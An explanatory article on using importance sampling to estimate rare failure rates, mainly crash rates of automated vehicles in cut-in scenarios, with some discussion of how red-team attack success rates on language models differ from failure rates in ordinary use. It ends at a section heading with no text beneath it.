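# Estimating how often failures found by search occur in real use: importance sampling in driving safety and its application to language models

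## Why does a failure found by search not show how often it happens?

Importance sampling is a statistical technique for estimating how often a rare event happens. A tester deliberately picks cases in which the event is likely, then adjusts the result to account for that choice. Engineers apply the technique to automated vehicles, cars that software drives for all or part of a trip, because crashes are rare per mile and waiting for them takes a very long time. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2016) uses it to estimate crash and injury rates for a simulated car driving behind a human-driven one. Developers of large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, now have a similar problem. They can often find a prompt that makes a model produce something it should not, and they would like to know how often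 that happens with ordinary users.

Engineers need a special technique to estimate failure rates because the usual ways of finding failures don't show how often those failures happen. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) separate three tasks that are often lumped together as "testing". Let $x$ be a sequence of events around the system, $p(x)$ its probability in the real environment, and $f(x)$ what happens when the system encounters it. Falsification is the search for any $x$ for which $f(x)$ is a failure. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failing $x$ with the largest $p(x)$. Failure probability estimation computes the chance of a failure when $x$ follows $p$. Only the last two tasks use $p$, so a falsification method can succeed without anyone knowing how common the failures it finds are.

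### One car cuts in front of another

Suppose a car on a highway changes lanes into the space ahead of an automated vehicle. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2019) describes such a cut-in by the gap between the cars and their relative speed (the rate at which the gap grows or shrinks) at the moment of the lane change. If the gap is 60 metres and the speeds are equal, the automated vehicle doesn't need to react. With a gap of 5 metres that shrinks by 10 metres per second, the cars would collide in half a second at those speeds.

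To falsify the vehicle, an engineer runs its driving software in a simulator and measures how close each run comes to a crash. Corso and colleagues describe the smallest distance between the two cars as a common measure. An optimisation algorithm then changes the gap and the relative speed from run to run to reduce that distance, and a distance of zero means the cars have crashed. Random guessing would also find a crash eventually, but most of its runs would be cut-ins that any vehicle can handle.

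Now suppose the engineer lets the algorithm make 1,200 runs and 1,000 of them end in a crash. Each of these searched failures (failures found because a procedure looked for them) proves that the vehicle can crash, and an engineer can replay it, find the fault and perhaps repair it. But the proportion of runs that crash, 83%, depends mostly on how the search went. Early runs are spread out and later runs cluster where crashes have already happened, so another 10,000 runs would probably push the proportion towards 100% even if the vehicle stayed the same. The crashes may also be near copies of one another. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most severe one, and leave the rest of the space unexplored. In that case the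 1,000 crashes would all belong to one failure mode, a group of failures that share a cause and lie close together among the possible situations.

The 1,200 simulated runs would be the same whether drivers cut in like that often or rarely, so they can't give the number of crashes per mile. If drivers do it once in 200,000 miles, and the vehicle crashes five times out of six, it has about 4 crashes per million miles from this cause alone. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses a benchmark of about 3 crashes of all kinds per million miles for the average human driver. If drivers cut in like that once in 200 million miles, the same vehicle has about 4 crashes per *billion* miles from this cause, and the engineer should probably spend the week on another problem.

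Recorded traffic suggests that real cut-ins are closer to the harmless end of the range. *Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning* (2024) reports that the cut-ins that made its test vehicle crash almost never happen in natural driving. Zhao and colleagues had already argued that worst-case testing, in which an algorithm constructs the most damaging situation it can, provides no information about risk on real roads because it ignores how likely that situation is.

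### Frequency times chance of failure

Estimating how often a failure happens also requires an exposure model, which is the probability distribution $p$ of the situations a system will meet in use. An engineer either fits this distribution to recorded use or samples situations directly from the records.

Feng, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part II*, built one for cut-ins. Their data came from the Safety Pilot Model Deployment, a University of Michigan programme that recorded 34.9 million miles of everyday driving by 2,842 vehicles. Sensors on 98 of these vehicles, all sedans, measured the distance to the car ahead and to the lane markings ten times a second. For each cut-in, the researchers recorded the gap and relative speed at the moment the car ahead crossed the lane marking. They kept cases with a gap under 90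 metres and speeds between 2 and 40 metres per second, which left 414,770 cut-ins. They then divided the possible combinations of gap and relative speed into 3,420 cells, each 2 metres by 0.4 metres per second, and estimated how often a cut-in falls in each.

Most drivers cut in at nearly the speed of the car they cut in front of. The most frequent combination of gap and relative speed was 14 metres at equal speeds. In every combination with a probability above one in a thousand, the gap was closing at no more than 2.4 metres per second or opening at no more than 1.2.

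A rate also needs a denominator. The exposure unit is what a rate counts failures per: a mile, a single encounter such as one cut-in, or, for a chatbot, an assistant turn, a conversation or a task. The natural rate is then the expected number of failures per exposure unit when situations follow the exposure model. With one cut-in as the unit, Feng and colleagues write it as a sum over all situations:

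$$r = \sum_x p(x)\,P(\text{failure} \mid x)$$

Each situation's contribution to the overall failure rate is its frequency multiplied by the chance that the system fails in it. A made-up example with three kinds of cut-in illustrates this.

| Kind of cut-in | Share of all cut-ins, $p$ | Chance of a crash | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable gap or equal speeds | 0.999 | 0 | 0 |
| Short gap, closing slowly | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.000001 |
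| Very short gap, closing fast | 0.00000001 | 5 in 6 | 0.000000008 |

The products add up to about one crash per million cut-ins. If the vehicle meets one cut-in every two miles, that is 0.5 crashes per million miles. The search from the previous example spent its runs in the bottom row, which supplies less than 1% of the total. Nearly all the crashes come from the middle row, where the vehicle avoids a crash 999 times out of 1,000, so a search for crashes would tend to move away from it. If one cut-in in 100,000 fell in the bottom row, the total would rise to 4.7 crashes per million miles, and about 90% of them would come from the kind of cut-in that the search found. The 5 in 6 crash rate for the bottom row is also a little too high, because an algorithm that drifts towards crashes overstates how often the vehicle crashes across the whole row.

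Only the product of a cell's frequency and difficulty matters, so an engineer can test large parts of the grid very little. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), a follow-up on the same recorded cut-ins, found 342 cells, about a tenth of the grid, where this product was high enough for the cell to count as critical.

A natural rate depends on both the system and the exposure model. For example, Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, publishes benchmark crash rates for human drivers in the places where its cars operate. For crashes with a serious injury or worse, the benchmark is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. Exposure may not explain all of this fourfold difference, because the cities have different drivers as well as different streets. But Waymo treats streets as part of the explanation, and adjusts each city's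 human rate to match the areas where its own cars drive most.

Liu and colleagues propose testing automated vehicles in two separate parts, one for competence and one for crash rate. The first resembles a driving licence exam. For cut-ins, they fitted a distribution to 11,701 recorded cases, sorted the possible situations by how hard the vehicle would have to brake, and picked test cases more densely where the risk was high. The vehicle runs each case three times and fails it if it collides once. The share of cases it passes measures its competence on the cases the researchers chose. The second part estimates a crash rate by having the vehicle drive through simulated traffic modelled on human behaviour.

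### Measuring the rate by driving

The direct way to measure a failure's natural rate is to drive the vehicle on public roads and count how often the failure happens. Real traffic supplies situations at their true frequencies, so no modeling is needed, but this takes a very large number of miles.

Take the most favourable case, in which the vehicle never fails. If its true failure rate is $r$ per unit, and the units are independent, the chance of $n$ units in a row without a failure is $(1-r)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below $r$, a tester needs a clean run so long that a vehicle with rate $r$ would manage it no more than 5% of the time. Setting $(1-r)^n = 0.05$ gives

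$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)} \approx \frac{3}{r},$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3 and $\ln(1-r)$ is close to $-r$ when $r$ is small. This is the rule of three, which Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For the human rate of 3 crashes per million miles, it asks for about one million miles without a crash.

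Driving a million miles is feasible, but deaths are much rarer than crashes, so testing for them takes many more miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a vehicle does no worse, its developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

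That is the minimum, and a real fleet will have some deaths. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet must drive to estimate its fatality rate to within 20%. The relative precision of a count depends only on the number of events, and 20% precision takes about 96 deaths. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that means driving 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same 100 cars about 400 years. A vehicle with half the fatality rate would need twice the miles. They concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety in terms of deaths before the public starts using the cars.

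Waymo has since come close to the smaller of those distances. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, which is about 3% of the larger distance, 8.8 billion miles. But Waymo drove those miles while already running its taxi service, and the RAND question was about evidence *before* release.

The rule of three also requires the tested units to come from the exposure model, a condition that is easy to forget once testing moves off the road. A million simulated cut-ins at a gap of 60 metres, all without a crash, put a tight bound on the crash rate at that gap but on nothing else. Kaur proves that when a test of an AI model finds no failures on cases from one distribution, the result places no upper limit on the failure rate under a different distribution, unless the tester adds an assumption that links the two. So the results of a search alone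 don't show the natural rate, whether the search finds no crashes or 1,000.

### Attackers' prompts and users' prompts

Red teams, the people and programs that try to make a language model produce forbidden output, usually report an attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the fraction of attacks that a judge counts as successful, and treats it as an estimate over a chosen distribution of harmful goals. Because the attacker chooses that distribution, an attack success rate of 80% describes the attacker's prompts, and ordinary users may send nothing like them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives both a failure rate on deliberately hard conversations and an estimate for ordinary traffic. On conversations selected because earlier models handled them badly, about 18% of GPT-5.5's replies broke the harassment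 policy (a score of 0.822). On conversations broadly representative of recent traffic, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of turns would potentially violate its harassment policy. The first rate is roughly 300 times the second. OpenAI calls the traffic estimate experimental, and better labelling could change the ratio, but the company states that error rates on the hard set do not represent average traffic.

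Searching finds failures with little testing but doesn't show how often they occur in real use. Waiting for failures to happen in real use does give a rate, but it takes longer as the system gets safer. For vehicles, recorded traffic makes it possible to combine the two approaches. Testers run mostly dangerous cut-ins, where another car merges closely in front, then multiply each result by an importance weight that corrects for the difference between how often that cut-in appears in the tests and in recorded traffic. How far can the resulting crash rate be trusted, and can logs of what people type to a language model be used in the same way as recorded traffic?

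## How does importance sampling recover the natural rate?

A natural rate is an average, and an average over one distribution equals a weighted average over another, as long as the second gives nonzero probability to every case that contributes to the first average. According to the review *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021), physicists first used this fact in 1950, to estimate the probability that nuclear particles get through a shield. Driving engineers want an average over the exposure model $p$ but draw their tests from a proposal distribution $q$ that makes crashes common.

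Let $x$ describe an encounter in enough detail to settle how it ends, and let $I(x)$ be 1 if the vehicle crashes and 0 if it doesn't. The natural rate $r$ is the average of $I(x)$ under $p$. Multiplying and dividing each term by $q(x)$ leaves the sum unchanged:

$$r = E_p[I(x)] = \sum_x I(x)\,p(x) = \sum_x I(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x) = E_q\!\left[I(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

The ratio $w(x) = p(x)/q(x)$ is the importance weight. If a kind of encounter turns up 5,000 times as often in the tests as in traffic, each crash in it counts as one five-thousandth of a crash. With $n$ tests $x_1, \dots, x_n$ drawn from $q$, the estimate of the natural rate is

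$$\hat r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,w(x_i).$$

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe the procedure in four steps. The tester starts from $p$ and picks a harsher $q$, draws test cases from $q$, runs the vehicle in each case and records a 1 or a 0, and averages the weighted results. In their simulator, $q$ was highway traffic in which the other drivers kept short gaps and changed lanes aggressively.

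The tester needs to know only the ratio $p/q$ for each test that ends in a crash, not how the vehicle works. This ratio is easy to calculate in a simulator, because the tester chose both distributions, but much harder on public roads. A company can send its cars to difficult junctions, but *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a review of ways to shorten such testing, found no study that calculated how many miles this would save.

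### Five crashes per million encounters

Suppose one encounter in 10,000 is a dangerous cut-in, 5% of dangerous cut-ins end in a crash, and no other encounters end in a crash. The natural rate is then $0.0001 \times 0.05$, or 5 crashes per million encounters.

How many tests a rate like this takes depends on the precision the tester wants. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, measure precision by the relative half-width, which is half the width of the confidence interval divided by the rate itself. An estimate of 5 per million with a relative half-width of 0.3 has an interval from 3.5 to 6.5. The variance of the weighted estimate is

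$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat r) = \frac{1}{n}\left(E_q[I(x)\,w(x)^2] - r^2\right),$$

and it follows that a relative half-width of at most $\beta$ takes

$$n \ge \frac{z^2}{\beta^2}\left(\frac{E_q[I(x)\,w(x)^2]}{r^2} - 1\right)$$

tests, where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For plus or minus 30%, the factor in front is $1.96^2/0.3^2$, about 42.7.

Plain sampling draws the tests from $p$, so every weight is 1 and the bracketed term becomes $1/r - 1$, which is about 200,000. The tester therefore needs about 8.5 million encounters.

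Now suppose half of the tests are dangerous cut-ins and half are ordinary encounters, with each group sampled in its natural proportions. Dangerous cut-ins make up 0.0001 of traffic and 0.5 of the tests, so each crash has a weight of 0.0002. A test ends in a crash with probability $0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.025$, and multiplying this by the weight gives 5 per million, the natural rate. The average of $I w^2$ is $0.025 \times 0.0002^2$, or one in a billion, which is 40 times $r^2$. The bracket is therefore 39, and the tester needs about 1,665 tests.

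A typical run of 1,665 tests has 42 crashes. The estimate is then $42 \times 0.0002 / 1665$, or 5.05 crashes per million encounters, give or take 30%. Plain sampling would also need about 43 crashes for that precision, but it would produce one every 200,000 encounters instead of every 40 tests. For a precision of 20% instead of 30%, the same arithmetic gives the 96 deaths that the RAND researchers required.

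A relative half-width means little without its confidence level. Zhao, Lam and colleagues stopped their simulations at a relative half-width of 0.2 with 80% confidence. Plain sampling would reach that target with about 41 crashes, slightly fewer than the 43 it needs in the example for a half-width of 0.3 with 95% confidence.

The variance is easier to interpret if we write $E_q[I w^2]$ as $E_p[I w]$, which is $r$ times the average weight of the crashes in natural traffic (Owen, 2018, *Monte Carlo*). The number of tests needed therefore falls almost in proportion to that average weight. A good proposal gives small weights to nearly all the crashes that would happen on the road, because a single common kind of crash with a large weight can cancel the gain.

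### What the proposal has to cover

Half of the tests go to ordinary encounters because a tester usually can't be sure that these never end in a crash, as the example assumed. If she could be sure, she could run only dangerous cut-ins, each crash would have a weight of 0.0001, and 811 tests would be enough. But suppose that one ordinary encounter in a million does end in a crash. The true rate is then 6 per million, but a tester who runs only dangerous cut-ins will get 5 per million however many tests she adds, with an interval that shrinks around 5.

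The estimate is unbiased if and only if $q(x)$ is positive wherever $I(x)\,p(x)$ is not zero, that is, wherever a failure could happen in real use. Where $q$ is zero, no tests are sampled, so the estimate leaves out any failures there. Even when this condition holds, if $q$ is tiny in some region, the tester can still miss the failures there in any number of tests they can run.

If the only aim is a small variance, the best possible proposal is $p$ restricted to failures:

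$$q^*(x) = \frac{I(x)\,p(x)}{r}$$

Under $q^*$, every test ends in a crash with weight $p/q^* = r$, so one test would give the exact rate. But to compute $q^*$, the tester must divide by $r$, the number she is trying to find, and must already know which encounters end in a crash.

Partial knowledge still helps a lot. Suppose an engineer finds that all the crashes come from the tenth of dangerous cut-ins with the shortest gaps, and that half of these end in a crash. If she runs only those, the weight falls to 0.00001 and she needs 43 tests instead of 811. Methods for finding a good $q$ try to approach $q^*$ in this way without knowing $r$.

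### Keeping some natural traffic in the tests

The usual protection against a badly chosen $q$ is to draw a fixed share of the tests from $p$ itself. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, calls this a defensive mixture. If a share $\lambda$ of the tests follows $p$ and the rest follows a harsher distribution $q_0$, the proposal is

$$q(x) = \lambda\,p(x) + (1-\lambda)\,q_0(x).$$

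Because $q(x)$ is never smaller than $\lambda\,p(x)$, no weight can exceed $1/\lambda$. Hesterberg generally sets $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.5.

The half-and-half plan in the cut-in example is almost exactly such a mixture, with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $q_0$ consisting only of dangerous cut-ins. The table shows the effect of other values of $\lambda$. In the last column, the rate is still 5 per million, but the tester guessed wrong and all the crashes happen in encounters she thought were harmless.

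| Share of tests drawn from natural traffic | Weight of a crash in a dangerous cut-in | Tests needed | Tests needed if the guess is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 8.5 million | 8.5 million |
| 50% | 0.0002 | 1,665 | 17 million |
| 10% | 0.00011 | 906 | 85 million |
| 0% | 0.0001 | 811 | no number is enough |

Drawing half the tests from natural traffic instead of none takes about 850 more tests, which a simulator can run easily. With this mix, the method needs at most twice as many tests as plain sampling, even if the guess is wrong.

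A defensive mixture also helps a tester who wants to estimate several quantities from one set of tests, because tests that are ideal for estimating the rate of rear-end crashes may be very poor for estimating how often the vehicle brakes hard. Hesterberg estimated the chance, 1%, that a standard normal variable exceeds 2.326, using a proposal centred on that threshold. This cut the variance by a factor of 37 compared with plain sampling, but when he used the same proposal to estimate the variable's mean, the variance was 1,433 times higher than with plain sampling. Drawing 10% of the sample from the original distribution removed most of the damage. In runs of 40 draws, the mean squared error for the mean fell from 16.4 to 0.096, and the error for the small probability barely rose.

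In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) built a defensive mixture into simulated highway traffic and tried shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. One vehicle model needed the fewest tests at 0.5 (114,000, against 185,000 at 0.1), and another at 0.3. They recommend 0.5 because a tester can't know in advance how inaccurate her assumptions about the vehicle are.

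A mixture can have more than two components. Owen suggests one for each known way a system can fail, and mentions a study of the electrical grid with about 5,000. The weight should then be $p$ divided by the density of the *whole* mixture. Dividing by the density of only the component that produced the test is also unbiased, but has a higher variance. In *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022) mix proposals based on different guesses about how the tested vehicle drives, and add a regression step to correct for the poor guesses. With the best possible correction, the variance is no larger than the best proposal alone would give on its share of the tests. With four equal components, a tester who doesn't know which guess is right would need at most four times as many tests as one who does.

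### When only relative frequencies are known

So far the tester has needed the actual value of $p(x)$. Sometimes she knows only how common situations are compared with one another, for example that one kind of request reaches a chatbot ten times as often as another, but not what share of all requests either kind makes up. She then has $\tilde p(x) = c\,p(x)$ with an unknown constant $c$. The self-normalised estimate divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$:

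$$\tilde r = \frac{\sum_i I(x_i)\,\tilde w(x_i)}{\sum_i \tilde w(x_i)}, \qquad \tilde w(x) = \frac{\tilde p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The constant appears in both sums and cancels.

However, self-normalising places a stricter condition on $q$, which must now be positive wherever $p$ is, even where no failure is possible, because the sum in the denominator has to represent all of traffic. If a tester ran only dangerous cut-ins, the weights would all be equal and the self-normalised estimate would be 5%, the crash rate among dangerous cut-ins. That is 10,000 times the crash rate among all encounters.

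Dividing by the sum of the weights also introduces a bias, as *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) notes, and for rare events it usually adds noise. In the half-and-half example, the number of tests needed rises only from 1,665 to about 1,793. The effect was much worse in Hesterberg's experiment with the 1% probability, where the self-normalised estimate with the pure proposal had a mean squared error of 4.14, against 0.068 for the ordinary weighted estimate and 2.475 for plain sampling. He recommends the ordinary estimate for small probabilities.

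Even the best $q$ leaves some noise in the self-normalised estimate. Owen's lectures show that this $q$ puts half of the tests in failures and half outside them. It would still need about 171 tests in the cut-in example, where the ideal $q^*$ would need one. *Zero variance self-normalized importance sampling via estimating equations* (Owen, 2025) shows that this limit comes from the self-normalised ratio and isn't inherent to the problem. Estimating the numerator and denominator separately can bring the variance close to zero, and so can a method Owen derives by rewriting the ratio as an equation to solve.

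### How many samples the weights are worth

Unequal weights waste samples, and the effective sample size measures how many. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) defines it through the ratio of two variances, one for samples drawn directly from $p$ and one for the weighted samples. In practice testers compute an approximation that uses only the weights:

$$n_e = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

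The effective sample size $n_e$ equals $n$ when all the weights are equal and is close to 1 when one weight is much larger than all the others combined. For large samples, $n_e/n$ approaches $1/E_q[w^2]$, which equals $1/(1 + \mathrm{Var}(w))$ because the weights average 1 under $q$.

The effective sample size can badly mislead someone estimating a rare failure. In the cut-in example, half of the weights are 0.0002 and half are almost exactly 2, so 1,665 tests have an effective sample size of about 833. But 833 encounters drawn from natural traffic would have only a 0.4% chance of containing a crash, whereas the weighted tests contain 42. Owen warns that the formula treats the weights as fixed numbers unrelated to the outcomes. In crash testing they are related, because the tester deliberately gives small weights to the cases likely to end in a crash.

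Applying the same formula to the crashes alone is a more useful check. Forty-two crashes with equal weights have an effective size of 42. If a forty-third crash then happened in an ordinary encounter, with a weight of 2, the effective size would drop to about 1 and the estimated rate would jump from 5 to roughly 1,200 per million, with that one crash accounting for nearly all of the estimate. A low effective size is a reason to distrust an estimate, but a high one is weaker evidence in its favour, because the formula leaves out crashes that the tests never produced.

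### Why long sequences break the weights

A few numbers describe a cut-in that lasts seconds. A drive of several miles, or a long conversation, is a sequence of choices by other people. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given what came before, so the weight is a product as well:

$$w(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p(u_t \mid s_t)}{q(u_t \mid s_t)}$$

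Here $s_t$ is the state of the traffic at step $t$ and $u_t$ is what the other road users do next. The formula omits the probabilities of the tested vehicle's decisions because the vehicle responds to a given state in the same way under $p$ and $q$, so those factors cancel. It also relies on the Markov assumption that other drivers' next moves depend only on the current state. Liu and colleagues make the same assumption when they compute the natural probability of each simulated drive.

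Small changes at every step compound quickly. Suppose a step's weight is 0.68 half of the time and 1.32 the other half. Its average is 1 and its variance is 0.1, so its average square is 1.1. If the steps are independent, these averages multiply, and after 100 steps the average squared weight is $1.1^{100}$, about 14,000. The effective sample size is the number of simulated drives divided by this average, so a million drives give an effective sample size of about 73. A typical drive has a weight of about 0.005, and fewer than 1% of drives supply about three quarters of the total weight.

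Owen gives the example of a software project with ten tasks of random duration, which takes 18 days on average and very occasionally more than 70. It took more than 70 days in two of 10,000 plain simulations. He first made all ten tasks four times as long on average. The effective sample size was 4.9 out of 10,000, and a single simulation had 43% of the weight. He then lengthened only the four tasks in which any delay holds up the whole project, and ran 200,000 simulations. The effective sample size was 7,470, and the estimated chance of taking more than 70 days was 3.2 in 100,000, with a variance about 1,200 times lower than plain sampling would give.

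People who train language models have run into the same problem when they reweight text from an older version of a model to train the current one. *TeamTR* (2026) measured it for a team of three language-model agents that are updated one at a time. With one agent updated, the effective sample size was 0.42 of the number of recorded sessions. With two, it was 0.18, almost exactly 0.42 squared, and the largest weight had grown from 87 to 312. The problem can appear even in the weights of single tokens, the word fragments that a model writes one after another. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the effective sample size for individual tokens fell below half their number by the eleventh training step, and the weight of a whole reply is the product of the weights of all its tokens.

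Trainers often cap the largest weights, which *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) describes as accepting some bias in exchange for less noise. Capping makes an estimated failure rate too low on average, because a cap can only make a failure count for less. A tester can also leave out the factors for steps after a failure, because a failure at step 20 can't depend on what happens at step 21. This doesn't help a driving test that stops at the crash, which has no later factors. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, prove that under mild assumptions the variance of the full product grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. They find cases in which the variance of shorter products grows only roughly with the square of the length, but they also construct two-step examples in which dropping factors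 increases the variance.

### Changing only a few moves

Driving researchers mostly avoid the problem by leaving nearly all the steps alone. Wherever $q$ equals $p$, the factor is exactly 1 and adds nothing to the variance. Feng and colleagues start from a known lower bound on the variance of a single weighted test,

$$\sigma^2 \ge r^2\left(e^{D(q^* \| \, q)} - 1\right),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the proposal lies from the ideal one. For a sequence, $D$ adds up over every step and every vehicle, so the bound grows exponentially with both. They prove that if the tester changes only a few critical variables and draws everything else from natural traffic, this part of the variance depends only on the critical variables.

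In their simulated highway, at most one nearby driver departs from natural behaviour at a time, and only when that driver could cause a crash. Nearby drivers made 381 manoeuvres per mile around one of the two vehicles they tested and 351 around the other. The method altered 6.5 and 5.4 of these, less than 2%. If each altered manoeuvre had a weight with variance 0.1, altering six would leave an effective sample size of 56% of the drives, while altering all 381 would leave practically nothing.

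The approach works only if a few moves decide whether the vehicle crashes. The second term of the variance formula grows when crashes depend on moves that the tester left at their natural frequencies. Feng and colleagues argue that this term is small because most crashes involve few vehicles. About 91.5% of people killed in American traffic crashes in 2018 were in crashes involving only one or two vehicles. A pile-up that needs three drivers to do something unusual in the same second would remain nearly as rare in the simulation as it is on the road.

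## Which search methods leave failures that can be reweighted?

An importance weight is $p(x)/q(x)$, so a tester can reweight a crash only if she knows $q(x)$, the probability that her search procedure would produce it. Most programs that search for crashes don't report this probability. An optimiser chooses run 501 based on the results of runs 1 to 500, and if it uses no randomness, it chooses the same situation for that run every time the search is repeated. Its $q$ for that run is then 1 for that situation and 0 for all others, but importance sampling requires $q$ to be positive wherever a crash could happen.

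She could instead add up the natural probabilities of the crashes the optimiser found. If situations are divided into cells, like the 3,420 cells of gap and relative speed for cut-ins, and the vehicle always crashes in a cell where it has crashed once, the sum is a lower bound on the natural crash rate. But if the optimiser found 5 of 300 crash cells, she can't tell how much the other 295 contribute. If gap and speed vary continuously, $p$ is a density and any single situation has probability zero, so the sum is zero too.

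Adding randomness to the search doesn't necessarily make its failures possible to reweight. Suppose she draws situations from $p$ and then nudges each one in the direction that makes it more dangerous. The nudges crowd samples into some regions and thin them out in others, and her weights have to correct for this change in density. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, note that the correction requires second derivatives of the safety score, which take too much computation for a long simulation. In their two-dimensional test problem, the nudges push all the samples onto a V-shaped line, so the density elsewhere is zero.

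Corso and colleagues group the methods similarly. They list optimisation, path planning and reinforcement learning (training a program by rewarding it) as ways to find failures, and put methods based on importance sampling in a separate group for estimating the probability of those failures.

### The most likely crash

Adaptive stress testing is a search method that does use $p$, so it's easy to mistake its output for a rate. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing. A learning program controls everything random in the simulator, such as wind or the movements of other aircraft. At each step it picks a disturbance and receives the logarithm of that disturbance's natural probability as a reward. A run that ends in failure earns a bonus, and a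 run that doesn't costs a penalty equal to the distance by which it missed. Logarithms add where probabilities multiply, so the program with the highest total reward has solved

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_T}\ \prod_t p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to the run ending in a failure.}$$

Adaptive stress testing returns only the best path it finds, which may account for a tiny part of the total failure probability. Suppose a vehicle can crash through one sequence of events with a probability of 1 in 10 million, and through 50,000 other sequences with a probability of 1 in a billion each. The method would ideally return the 1-in-10-million sequence, which accounts for 0.2% of the crashes.

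The share of adaptive stress testing runs that end in a crash doesn't estimate the real crash rate either. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. Another vehicle cut in front of the truck while simulated sensor noise distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Plain sampling from the noise model produced no crashes in 2,000 runs, while adaptive stress testing, after training, produced a crash in 94.6% of 300 runs. When the researchers were choosing settings for the learning program, the share of runs that crashed ranged from 3% to 100% with the same truck software and scenario.

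Only the 2,000 plain runs bound the crash rate. By the rule of three, the truck crashes in fewer than about 1.5 of every 1,000 such cut-ins. This bound holds only for the assumed noise, which Warner and colleagues set to the maximum a sensor's specification allows, without fitting it to recordings.

### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method also moves towards failures in rounds, but the tester always knows $q$. She chooses a family of distributions $q_\theta$ with a formula for the probability of each situation, and starts with a member close to $p$. She draws $N$ tests, scores how close each came to a crash, and takes the worst few per cent. Then she refits $\theta$ so that the family puts as much probability as possible on those tests, counting each one by its importance weight:

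$$\theta_{k+1} = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{x_i \text{ among the worst}\}\ \frac{p(x_i)}{q_{\theta_k}(x_i)}\ \log q_\theta(x_i)$$

With the weights, she fits situations that are both dangerous and common, rather than those the current $q$ favours. She repeats the round with the refitted distribution, and the worst few per cent of the new tests come closer to a crash than before. Once all of those worst tests are crashes, she refits to the crashes alone. Finally, she draws a fresh set of tests from the last $q$ and uses them to compute the weighted estimate.

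In a made-up example, a crash depends on one number, how hard the driver ahead brakes, which follows a standard normal distribution in natural traffic. The vehicle crashes whenever the number exceeds 4, which happens 32 times per million. The tester can choose any normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and runs 1,000 tests per round.

| Round | Mean of $q$ | Threshold for the worst 10% | New mean after refitting |
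|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4 (the crash threshold) | 4.23 |

In the third round about a quarter of the tests crash, so the threshold stops at 4. From the final distribution, 59% of tests crash, and 1,000 tests give the rate to within about 13% with 95% confidence. The procedure takes 4,000 runs, and plain sampling would need about 7 million for the same precision.

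The method depends on the family of distributions being flexible enough to cover all the failures. If the vehicle also crashed whenever the number fell below −4, the true rate would be 63 per million, but a bell curve centred on 4.23 would practically never produce those crashes, so the tester would still estimate about 32 per million. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as the method's main weakness for complicated systems.

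### Cross-entropy in simulated highway traffic

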